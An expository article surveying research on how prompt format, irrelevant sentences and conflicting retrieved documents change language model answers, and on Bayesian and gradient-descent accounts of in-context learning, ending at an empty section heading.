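# How Prompt Formatting, Irrelevant Text and Conflicting Documents Change Language Model Answers, and What This Shows About In-Context Learning

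## In-context learning and three ways a prompt can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes which text is likely to come next. Users intend a new question to get a new answer, but answers can also depend on details they consider incidental, such as the punctuation around a question or a stray sentence on another subject. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, meaning how much a model's outputs or scores change when someone alters the prompt without changing the question. A related problem arises when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In that case the content has changed, and people disagree about whether the answer should change with it.

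### From a prompt to probabilities

The model's software splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the error (Millière 2023, *The Alignment Problem in Context*). The weights then stay fixed unless developers train the model further.

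Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind the models discussed here, the layers contain feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. At the last position of the prompt, a head computes a weight αₚ for every position p and adds this sum to the running vector there:

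o = Σₚ αₚ W xₚ

Here xₚ is the vector at position p and W is a matrix fixed by training. A head with most of its weight on the word "Paris" therefore adds mostly information derived from that word to the position where the prediction forms. A sentence at the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom only through attention.

From the final vector the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

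P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

A token's probability depends only on the differences between its logit and the other tokens' logits. If its logit falls by 2.3 and the others stay the same, its odds against each other token fall about tenfold. A token can also lose probability when its own logit stays the same but another token's logit rises. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) insist on separating these two cases in *The Intrusion Pathway* because they point to different faults inside the model.

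Token probabilities can change a lot without changing the model's answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put distracting text before capital-city questions and tracked the logits in Llama-3.1-8B. The distracting token's average rank among all candidates rose from about 1,757th to about 38th, while the correct token's average rank stayed at 1.00. Counting only correct answers would miss this large effect on the logits.

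Experiments on prompts use several types of model, and a result from one type may not hold for another. A base model has had only next-token training. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers, though in some model families the user can switch this off. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, switched it off in the Qwen3 models so that the text they scored would not include the working. Work on internal mechanisms relies heavily on small base models, because researchers need open weights to examine them. The five models in *The Intrusion Pathway*, for example, are all base models, and the largest has eight billion parameters.

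### In-context learning

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a new task, or to do a task better, without changing the model's weights. This closely follows the definition in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). Millière recounts that before in-context learning, developers had to train separate models for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. With a large enough model, they can write a prompt instead.

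The standard form is few-shot prompting. The prompt holds several demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs, and then a new input. In Millière's notation the model receives

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x

and has to produce an output ŷ for x that fits whatever rule links the pairs. A sentiment-classification prompt with two demonstrations looks like this:

```
Review: A warm, funny film.
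Sentiment: positive

Review: I walked out after an hour.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The acting is superb.
Sentiment:
```

A competent model gives "positive" most of the probability at the final position.

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that research has focused too much on the few-shot case. They count as in-context learning any situation in which earlier text non-trivially reduces the error on later predictions. This ranges from matching a pronoun with its noun to following an instruction, which even base models do to some degree. They also suggest that the mechanisms behind different kinds of in-context learning may interfere with one another. If so, it would be a mistake to study demonstrations separately from the rest of the prompt.

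### A separator, a stray sentence and a wrong document

Replacing each colon in the sentiment prompt with a double bar turns the last review into "Review || The acting is superb." The reviews, the labels and their order stay the same. Only the prompt format changes, meaning the separators, spacing, casing, field names and option labels that surround the content. A person would see the two versions as the same exercise, but the network receives different token sequences, and nothing in its architecture guarantees that they lead to the same output.

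Suppose we restore the colons and put "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." above the first review. This sentence is irrelevant context, meaning coherent text with no bearing on the answer. The task stays the same, but every attention head now has more positions over which to spread its weight.

The third change can occur in retrieval-augmented generation, which many deployed systems use. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a search system returns a ranked list of documents, software inserts them into a prompt template, and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the inserted document reads "The capital of France is Tokyo." The model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without help from the prompt, favours Paris,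 so there is a knowledge conflict. Xu, Qi and colleagues, in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, distinguish conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, between documents in the same prompt, and within the memory itself. Changing the prompt can create only the first two kinds.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, ran this kind of test on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, starting from 155 facts. They told the models to use a relevant document even where it conflicted with their knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. The expected answer was therefore Tokyo with the false document, and Paris with a true document, a sentence about Ottawa, or a sentence about snow melting on hills. In most conditions, the models gave both the expected answer and the expected account of where it came from in 92–100% of runs. The exception was the smallest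 model with irrelevant facts, which did so in 81–82% of runs, and most of its failures there were refusals. This is about as easy as a conflict gets, because the documents were one sentence long and the models had an explicit rule for handling them. Still, the results show that models can treat false and irrelevant documents differently when told how to handle each.

### Five kinds of added context

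Kukreja, Gupta and their colleagues sort the text that can accompany a question into five classes. They illustrate each class with a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" and report how much that sentence shifts the logit of the correct token, "Berlin".

| Kind | What it is | Example | Shift in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Text containing the right answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
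| Counterfactual | A coherent rival answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | The same relation, about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random | An arbitrary token or short string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The related sentence helps because it works as a single demonstration of the task. The result for the irrelevant sentence is more surprising. With a longer sentence, "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently.", the drop in the logit of "Berlin" grows to 2.3, nearly as large as the drop caused by a false sentence about Germany. But these figures are for one query, and the model's answer also depends on the logits of other candidates. The irrelevant sentence is less likely to change the answer than the two numbers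 suggest because, unlike the false sentence, it doesn't name another city as the capital.

Other researchers define these categories differently, which makes results hard to compare. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for handling context, uses only gold, conflicting and irrelevant text. For one of its datasets, the "irrelevant" passages come from the same Wikipedia page as the right one, and an automatic ranker picks them for their closeness to the question. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), those would count as "hard" irrelevant contexts, which are on the same topic but lack the answer, while "easy" ones are on a different topic. In Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), *Better and Worse with Scale*, the example of a related sentence for the Germany question is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which shares a subject area with the question but does not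 demonstrate the task. The meaning of "counterfactual" also varies. Niu and colleagues follow a false sentence about bananas with a question about mangoes, so their false statements do not contradict the answer.

Distractors can belong to more than one of these classes. A distractor is added text that doesn't support the correct answer but may draw the model away from it, and it can be on the same topic as the question. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) labels a document as distracting if it contradicts the correct answer, offers plausible but misleading facts, or discusses something in the question without hinting at the answer. A finding that "irrelevant text does harm" could come from testing any of these kinds of text, and a passage from the right encyclopedia page that lacks the answer is a much harder test than a remark about computers.

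### What an ideal reader would do

Calling a model too sensitive assumes some view of which changes should matter. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) offer one in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* by describing how an ideal question-answering model would behave. They first separate the questions a model can answer correctly without context from those it cannot. The ideal model answers correctly when given a passage that contains the answer, even with distracting text appended. If given only an irrelevant passage, it gives the same answer it would have given with no passage, even if that answer is wrong. When a relevant passage conflicts with its knowledge, it switches to the passage's answer.

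A new separator should likewise have no effect, as long as a reader can still tell where each review ends and its label begins. A strict standard requires the model to give the same probabilities under every equivalent format, while a loose one requires only the same answer. A user would notice a change in the answer rather than in the probabilities.

Some related text should influence the answer. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the fragment "In Argentina, people speak the language of" and found "love" and "football" among the top continuations. When they put a sentence about the primary language of Russia before the fragment, the top continuations shifted to Spanish. The added sentence did not contain the answer, but it clarified that the prompt was asking for an actual language, and an ideal reader would use it in the same way. Demonstrations are also meant to change the answer by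 clarifying the question.

Shaier and colleagues argue that relevant context should always override what a model learned in training because the world changes, but this rule is contestable. Their example is a model whose training text has Barack Obama as the current US president and whose prompt contains a passage naming Joe Biden. The argument is good for stale knowledge, but under the same rule the ideal reader would repeat the obvious error in the Tokyo document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) object that earlier studies mostly looked at question answering over a supplied text and so assumed the text should prevail, whereas tasks differ in how much they depend on the model's own knowledge. Their objection seems right. The answer is Tokyo if a user asks what the document claims, but a model asked where the French government sits should disregard the document unless its source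 is more credible than the training data. A contradicting document should therefore sometimes change the answer, and whether a high rate of following documents is good or bad depends on the task.

### Why unexplained prompt effects matter for safety

Anwar and colleagues list in-context learning first among 18 open problems in making language models safe, describing it as a black box. Developers use it to steer models towards the behaviour they want, engineers build agents on it, and attackers use it to get round safeguards. The researchers argue that if nobody understands how prompts change behaviour, it is hard to predict whether a prompt will bring out a dangerous capability or bypass a safeguard in a deployed model. This also matters for ordinary testing, because users send a model different prompts from the ones its developer tested. The test results apply to users' prompts only if the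 differences between the two sets don't affect behaviour, and a changed separator is about the smallest possible difference.

Millière goes further and argues that models pick up a task from the prompt through the same capacity that malicious prompts exploit, so developers cannot remove the weakness without badly damaging what makes the models useful. His evidence concerns deliberate attacks, whereas changes in punctuation and stray sentences involve no attacker. A model that copes with these changes may still fail under a deliberate attack.

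How worrying these effects are depends partly on what a prompt does inside the model. There are three main accounts. The first is that a prompt selects a task the model already learned in training, and the demonstrations mostly serve to identify that task. The second is that the trained weights can run a learning algorithm, perhaps something like gradient descent, that uses the demonstrations as data. The third attributes the effects to particular attention heads that copy earlier text or carry information about the task to where the model forms its answer.

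Some researchers think much of the reported sensitivity comes from how experimenters word prompts, limit output length and score answers. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) argues this about the surprising result that adding random documents to a retrieval prompt raises accuracy. The paper found that the gain depends heavily on the model, and attributes it to a particular combination of prompt wording, output limits and evaluation protocol.

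## The view that a prompt selects a task learned in training

An encyclopedia entry on a person usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, while recipes and film reviews follow different orders. A model will predict the next token of an unfamiliar document more accurately if it can tell from the opening lines what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning grows out of this skill, and that the demonstrations in a prompt are clues about which familiar task is under way. This is called task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which a model acquires a new input-output rule from the demonstrations.

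### Inferring the task behind a document

Xie and colleagues treat the training text as a mixture. Each document comes from one hidden "concept", which fixes how likely each token is to follow the ones before it. If we call the concept a task and write it t, a model that predicts such text perfectly has to average over the tasks it might be looking at:

p(output | prompt) = Σₜ p(output | prompt, t) · p(t | prompt)

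The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a task given the whole prompt. When the demonstrations put nearly all of the posterior on one task, the sum reduces to that task's prediction, and the model seems to have learned the task from a few examples.

Real networks should come close to this, because a predictor's average training loss equals the Bayesian predictor's loss plus a penalty for departing from it, and the penalty is never negative. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from this identity. The identity implies that a sufficiently well-trained network gives roughly Bayesian answers on prompts that resemble its training text, whatever computation it uses. The Bayesian account therefore describes behaviour without specifying the mechanism. It conflicts with accounts based on gradient descent or copying heads only where they predict different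 answers.

But few-shot prompts don't closely resemble ordinary text. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", to which GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, gives "Polish" as the most likely continuation. A biography wouldn't normally go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Their main theorem deals with this mismatch by comparing the information that an example carries about the right concept with the error caused by the unnatural join between examples. They measure the information as the average log of how much more probable the example's tokens are under that concept than under a rival. If the information exceeds the error for every rival concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples help because the inputs, like the labels, carry information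 about the concept.

For this theorem, Xie and colleagues assume that no separator between examples is much more likely under one concept than another. They note that a badly chosen separator could look like part of the input. The separator's error counts once per example in their inequality, so a bad enough separator voids the guarantee no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Small transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent kind of network) both learned in context after training on it, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning depended on the mixture of concepts, and failed when the training text came from a single concept or contained every possible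 transition at random.

GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unusual structure of a few-shot prompt lowers accuracy at first, which would make the dip a temporary effect of format.

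*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later Bayesian accounts, including one that treats language models as topic models. As evidence against such accounts, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a finding that language models break the martingale property, which Bayesian learning must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information.

### A format against the demonstrations

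Bayes' rule splits the posterior into parts that match the parts of a prompt:

p(t | prompt) ∝ π(t) · p(format | t) · Πₙ p(xₙ, yₙ | t)

The prior π(t) is how common the task was in training. The format likelihood is how often that format accompanied that task. The product has one factor for each demonstration. A full version has one more factor for the new input. In the following example, the new input is assumed to be equally likely under every task.

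Suppose a model has learned two tasks, with even prior odds. The format is 20 times more likely under the wrong task, perhaps because a double bar mostly appeared in another kind of text. Each demonstration is three times more likely under the right task. After N demonstrations, the odds in favor of the right task are 3ᴺ to 20. With a neutral format, they would be 3ᴺ to 1.

| Demonstrations | Right task, misleading format | Right task, neutral format | Gap in points |
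|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 13% | 75% | 62 |
| 3 | 57% | 96% | 39 |
| 5 | 92% | 99.6% | 7 |

On this account, sensitivity to format is not a malfunction, because a good predictor should use the format as evidence of the task if the two went together in the training text. With few demonstrations, that evidence can outweigh the rest. The account also implies that the effect should fade as demonstrations are added, because their contribution grows while the format's stays fixed. But the effect need not fade steadily. In the table, the gap between the neutral and misleading prompts is wider with one demonstration than with none, because a single demonstration helps the neutral prompt much more.

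How fast the effect fades depends on the demonstrations. Tong and colleagues give the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", which fits both "capital" and "largest city". Each pair is about as likely under either rule, so more pairs like these would barely reduce a 20-to-1 handicap. The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals at once. Some experiments find that the spread, the gap between the best and worst scores across equivalent formats, persists from one demonstration to five. That result counts against the Bayesian account only if the five demonstrations were informative enough to outweigh the formats.

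### Instructions that training never paired with the task

The worked example assumes that the format appeared with the right task at least occasionally in training. In October 2026, Tong and colleagues described what happens when it never did. They use "instruction" to include a sentence at the top of the prompt, an operator such as +, or a field name in a record. They call an instruction supported for a task if the two had a nonzero probability of being paired in training, and unsupported otherwise.

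Support does not depend on whether the wording is correct. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply". A model's training data may contain the word thousands of times in text about code, where it means "undo", and never in a request to draft an email. An email request that uses "revert" to mean "reply" would then be unsupported, even though the usage is correct. The paper distinguishes seven prompt structures by support and by the position of the instruction.

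| Where the instruction appears | Support | Example | Effect as demonstrations are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the top | Supported | "Classify ticket priority." | Fixed |
| Once, at the top | Unsupported | "revert", meaning "reply" | Fixed, if finite |
| Same text in every record | Supported | The field "task: sentiment" | Fixed |
| Same text in every record | Unsupported | A company's private label, "operation: Atlas" | Fixed, if finite |
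| Different text in each record | Supported | "sentiment" in one, "tone" in another | Each can add evidence for the task |
| Different text in each record | Unsupported | "triage_acme", then "route_7G" | Each can add a cost |
| Mostly one supported text, with some corruptions | Mixed | "sentimnet" in a few records | Each corruption can add a cost |

For supported instructions, the paper proves that once N is large enough

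|M(y | prompt) − p(y | x, t*)| ≤ β·e^(−αN) + ε

Here M is the probability the actual model gives to an answer y, and p is the probability of y under the right task t*. The rate α depends on how well an average demonstration distinguishes the right task from its closest rival. The constant β covers everything that does not grow with N, including the prior and the instruction. The last term, ε, is the gap between the actual model and the ideal Bayesian one.

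The proof follows the worked example but allows for chance variation. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds against each rival task grow in proportion to N, so the rival's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially. In the example, the odds on the wrong task are 20·3^(−N), so β is 20 and α is ln 3, about 1.1. With one demonstration the bound is 6.7. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until the third demonstration. Few-shot prompts often contain only a few demonstrations, and a guarantee for large N is of little use for such prompts.

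This argument fails for an unsupported instruction. A format likelihood of zero makes the posterior of the right task zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. A network still answers such a prompt, so Tong and colleagues replace the zero with a nonzero value. They draw a straight line from the embedding of a supported instruction (the vectors that represent its tokens) to the embedding of the unsupported one, and extend the log-odds smoothly along that line. The resulting handicap is finite and does not depend on N. It multiplies β but does not change α, so the error still falls exponentially, apart from the model's own gap.

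Repeating the odd instruction in every record does no more harm than using it once, because the paper treats the copies as a single choice made for the whole prompt. Five different odd labels count as five choices. If the format in the worked example is neutral but each demonstration has its own strange label favouring the wrong task 2 to 1, each demonstration moves the odds towards the right task by only 1.5 to 1. The right task then reaches 88% after five demonstrations instead of 99.6%. If each label favours the wrong task 4 to 1, every added demonstration does net harm, and the right task falls to 19% after five and 5% after ten. In general, the model converges on the right task as long as the labels favour the wrong task less strongly, on average, than the evidence in the demonstrations favours the right one. Typos do harm only in the records they corrupt, so a few misspellings in a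 long prompt have little effect.

The single-choice rule for copies is an assumption about how prompts are produced, and it differs from Xie and colleagues' theorem, where a bad separator adds a penalty at every example. Tong and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn the rule. They trained small models on prompts that repeated a single demonstration showing that 0 and 0 give 0. This fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, so only the instructions could reveal the task. When the training prompts mixed copied and independent instructions, the models' preference between tasks changed with the number of distinct instructions and not detectably with the number of copies, as the rule predicts. But each distinct instruction shifted the log-odds by only about 0.0003, whereas under the rules that generated the data, one matching instruction should have shifted them by about 1.3.

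### Experiments with the Qwen3 models

The most direct test on a large pretrained model uses three-digit addition. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, between 1 and 50 demonstrations and one fixed question whose answer is 1345. Every demonstration gave the sum as its output, whatever operator it showed. One condition used + throughout, another used × throughout, and a third used ×, / or −, chosen separately for each demonstration. The researchers tracked how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations.

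With +, it hardly moved. With × throughout, it moved a lot at first and then settled as the model came to treat × as a sign for addition. With changing operators, it kept jumping even late in the series, and confidence in the right digits stayed low. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern. The fixed and accumulating costs predict this. But the test used only one question and one answer, and nobody outside Alibaba can check which operators accompanied sums in Qwen's training text. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the second point and claim only to have compared consistent with varying mismatch, not to have tested literal zero probability. Almost any theory of how models read would also explain the result, since a prompt with three different wrong operators is more confusing than one that repeats the same wrong operator.

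Another experiment varied how informative the demonstrations were. The model had to name a sport when given a country. In the "identifying" demonstrations, the sport was distinctive of the country, while the "ambiguous" demonstrations fitted several rules.

| Demonstrations | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 12% | 18% |
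| 4 | 27% | 54% | 15% | 41% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 16% | 56% |

The theory predicts this growing gap. A related task, which asked for a person associated with a company, fits the theory less well. The identifying demonstrations again did better, but their advantage did not grow with their number, and the larger model's accuracy with them fell from 94% at two demonstrations to 85% at eight. Accuracy should not fall this way if the posterior concentrates on the right task. These experiments also vary the demonstrations and the operators separately. Testing the theory's most distinctive prediction, that format effects vanish sooner when the demonstrations are more informative, would require varying both together.

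Tong and colleagues also moved the embedding of "Perform addition modulo 17." in small steps towards that of "Perform subtraction modulo 17." in Qwen3-4B, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The log probability of the correct answer changed slowly near the addition instruction and more than five times as fast in the middle of the path. A second path, towards a meaningless endpoint, gave a similar ratio. So small departures from a familiar instruction did little harm. This pattern is consistent with a model that switches between known tasks, though it doesn't show that the switch follows Bayes' rule.

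### The earlier version of the theory

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had published a related analysis, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, in March. They defined an instruction as correct if it is more probable under the right task than under any other, and incorrect otherwise. They derived exponential convergence for five of six prompt structures, including prompts with a single incorrect instruction and prompts that repeat the same incorrect instruction in every demonstration. The exception was prompts with a different incorrect instruction in each demonstration.

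For that exception, the March bound contains a term that does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate, and Tong and colleagues call the result a failure of convergence. This overstates it, because an upper limit on the error can stay high even if the error does not. In October, they proved that varying instructions do allow convergence when their average penalty is low enough, but that with two tasks and a high enough penalty the posterior goes to the wrong one. They also dropped their March assumption that training recovers the Bayesian predictor up to ordinary approximation error, which had obscured the question of what a model does with prompts unlike its training text.

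The two papers are not independent evidence because they report the same accuracies for the sport and company tasks at eight demonstrations, and both use the operator test on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They describe the measurements in the operator test differently. The March paper reports the gradient of the output with respect to the instruction tokens, which rises with more demonstrations when operators vary. The October paper reports the change in log probability from one demonstration count to the next, and describes it as irregular.

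### Prompts far from the training text

The guarantee for unsupported instructions depends mainly on replacing the zero with a finite value, because evidence that grows with every demonstration must eventually outweigh a fixed penalty. Tong and colleagues note in an appendix that any finite value would give the same exponential rate. Training cannot determine this value, because training loss places no restriction on prompts that have zero probability in the training text. Tong and colleagues also show how to alter a smooth predictor so that it keeps its answers on every supported instruction but gives an arbitrarily different answer on an unsupported one.

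The researchers measured the remaining term, ε, in a setting where they could compute the Bayesian answer exactly. Five small transformers learned addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17 from supported instructions. The researchers then moved the instruction away from a supported one and recorded the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian reference. With 64 demonstrations, this difference averaged 0.10 at a quarter of the typical distance between two supported instructions, 0.46 at the full distance and 0.56 at four times the distance. An error of 0.46 is large enough that the exponential term hardly matters. Adding demonstrations did not close the gap, since the difference at the full distance was only 0.32 with a single demonstration.

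The trained models did worse than the exact Bayesian calculation even on familiar material. In a related test with the same three operations, only a quarter of the demonstrations, on average, distinguished the operations. With 64 demonstrations, the exact calculation left about one part in 100 million of the posterior on the wrong tasks, while the small transformers' average error was 4.8%. Both errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew, as the theory predicts. These networks were tiny, and Qwen3's recovery from the × sign suggests that large ones cope better with consistent oddities. But nobody can compute the Bayesian reference for Qwen3, so ε is unknown for the models people use.

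### Tasks that were never in training

If models only select tasks learned in training, they cannot pick up a new rule from examples, because a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the demonstrations. Small-scale experiments support this. Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on prompts from five concepts that its training text did not contain.

Tong and colleagues work around this by breaking a new task into familiar steps. They trained small models on three operations modulo 17 (add 1, double, and subtract 3). Applied in that order, these compute 2x − 1, which the models never saw as a single task. When asked for 2x − 1 directly, the models were wrong about 96% of the time at every number of demonstrations from 1 to 64, no better than guessing among 17 answers. When they followed the three familiar steps, the error fell from 46% with one demonstration to 0.8% with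 64. With a plan of the same length that started with two unfamiliar steps, the error stayed close to 90%, so writing out intermediate results was not enough to help.

Errors in the separate steps add up, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. More importantly, the models received the plan. The argument explains how a model might carry out a new task that somebody has already divided into steps, but not how it could work out those steps from input-output pairs alone.

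It is also hard to tell which tasks are new to a large language model. Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset partly because nobody can easily check whether a given task occurs in a web-scale corpus. If a model succeeds at almost any seemingly novel task, a defender of the selection view can propose that the training data included the task or its parts. Testing the view requires an experiment in which the researchers control the training data and know that the test rule is absent from it. If the model still learns the rule from demonstrations, selection cannot be the whole explanation.

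## The view that the model runs a learning algorithm on the prompt

Linear regression lets researchers control exactly which functions a model trains on. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used it to test a small transformer on new functions, and the model predicted them almost as well as the best statistical method for the problem. The view that a model's weights can encode a learning algorithm starts from this result. On this view, the rule that the algorithm fits to the demonstrations exists only in the vectors the model computes for that prompt.

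### Fitting functions that were absent from training

The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and no training on text. For each training prompt, the researchers drew 20 random weights w and a series of random inputs x, each a list of 20 numbers, and computed every output as the weighted sum w·x. The model learned to predict each output from the pairs before it. After training it on about 32 million sets of weights, they tested it on new ones. Errors were scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the examples, reaches zero at 20 examples, because 20 equations are enough to fix 20 unknowns.

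Picking a stored function from memory cannot explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. When they trained the model on only 10,000 functions, it did about as well as before, although the best match would then have given an error of about 0.5. However, the model learned only new functions from the prompt and not a new kind of task, because it had already been trained on linear regression.

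The researchers trained separate models on three harder classes of function and compared each with a standard method fitted to the same examples.

| Functions | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Standard method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 of 20 weights non-zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network trained on the examples) |

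The comparison on trees favours the transformer, which was trained on trees that depend only on whether each input is positive. When the researchers gave XGBoost just the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the algorithm. They used functions with eight weights and included prompts with fewer than eight examples. Many sets of weights fit such a prompt perfectly, so different algorithms give different predictions. A 16-layer transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of a single step of gradient descent. The algorithm that a model matched also depended on its size and on the noise in the data, and models of other depths behaved like other standard methods. The researchers also decoded the fitted weights from the vectors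 in the later layers, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Agreement with least squares is weak evidence of how a model computes its answers, for the same reason that roughly Bayesian answers are. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes the known result that least squares is the best possible predictor for noiseless prompts of this kind, so any well-trained network should come close to it on familiar inputs. Evidence for a particular algorithm therefore has to come from the weights or from prompts unlike the training data.

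### How attention can take one step of gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a single attention layer is enough for one step. Suppose the rule has the form y = w·x, with just one weight w. The squared-error loss over the demonstrations is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With step size η, one step gives

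w′ = w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for the input 3 is 6. One step reaches the exact answer because 0.2 is one divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4. Other step sizes would undershoot or overshoot.

With a starting weight of 0, the prediction for a new input x can be rearranged as

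w′·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

This has the form of attention. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, and the match determines how much of each position's "value" vector it adds to a total. Here the key is the demonstration's input, the query is the new input and the value is the demonstration's label. If the head's fixed output matrix multiplies the total by η, the head outputs the prediction that gradient descent would have made, without computing w′ explicitly.

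| Pair | Match with the input 3 | Label | Contribution (match × label × 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| (2, −3) | 6 | −3 | −3.6 |

The first two pairs give a prediction of 6, and adding the misleading pair (2, −3) lowers it to 2.4. This example keeps the multiplier at 0.2. Von Oswald and colleagues instead average the loss over the pairs, so the multiplier shrinks as pairs are added. Under their version, a prompt that gave 6 with two pairs would give 1.6 with all three.

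Later layers can take more steps. In the construction, the layer also subtracts from each demonstration's label the part that the new weight already explains, and the next layer fits the remainder.

The construction uses linear attention, which uses the matches directly as weights. Ordinary attention puts them through a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. With the two correct pairs, a softmax head would return a weighted average of the labels 2 and 4, about 3.9 before any rescaling. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained models with softmax attention. After small changes to the architecture, these models also resembled gradient descent, but less closely than the linear models did.

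### A prediction about order

Swapping the pairs in the table changes nothing, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If a language model works this way, its answer should not depend on the order of its demonstrations, a prediction that experiments can test.

A failure would be evidence against this algorithm but not against all learning algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues also considered gradient descent that updates the weight after each example. With the same step size and the three pairs in the table's order, that method predicts about −2.6 for the input 3. If the misleading pair comes first instead of last, it predicts about 4.5. Later examples count for more because each update partly overwrites the ones before it.

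### What training produces

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts with ten examples and inputs of ten numbers each, then compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two made nearly identical predictions on 10,000 new tasks. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. These results together are much stronger evidence for a mechanism than agreement on predictions alone.

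Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, backed this up with a proof. They showed that training one layer of linear attention from a suitable random starting point reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the trained layer makes predictions on new tasks about as well as the best linear predictor.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper models, with two or five layers, outperformed plain gradient descent, and that a variant which also transforms the inputs at each step described them better. In the five-layer models, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved performance. The claim that a trained transformer runs gradient descent is therefore well supported for one linear layer, but holds less exactly for models closer to those used in practice.

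These experiments also made the task easier by placing each input and its label in the same vector, whereas text puts them in separate tokens. When the researchers put them in separate vectors, a two-layer model with softmax attention still learned to match one step of gradient descent. Its first layer appeared to copy each label into the vector of the neighbouring input, leaving only the second layer for the regression.

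### Sensitivity as bad data or unfamiliar conditions

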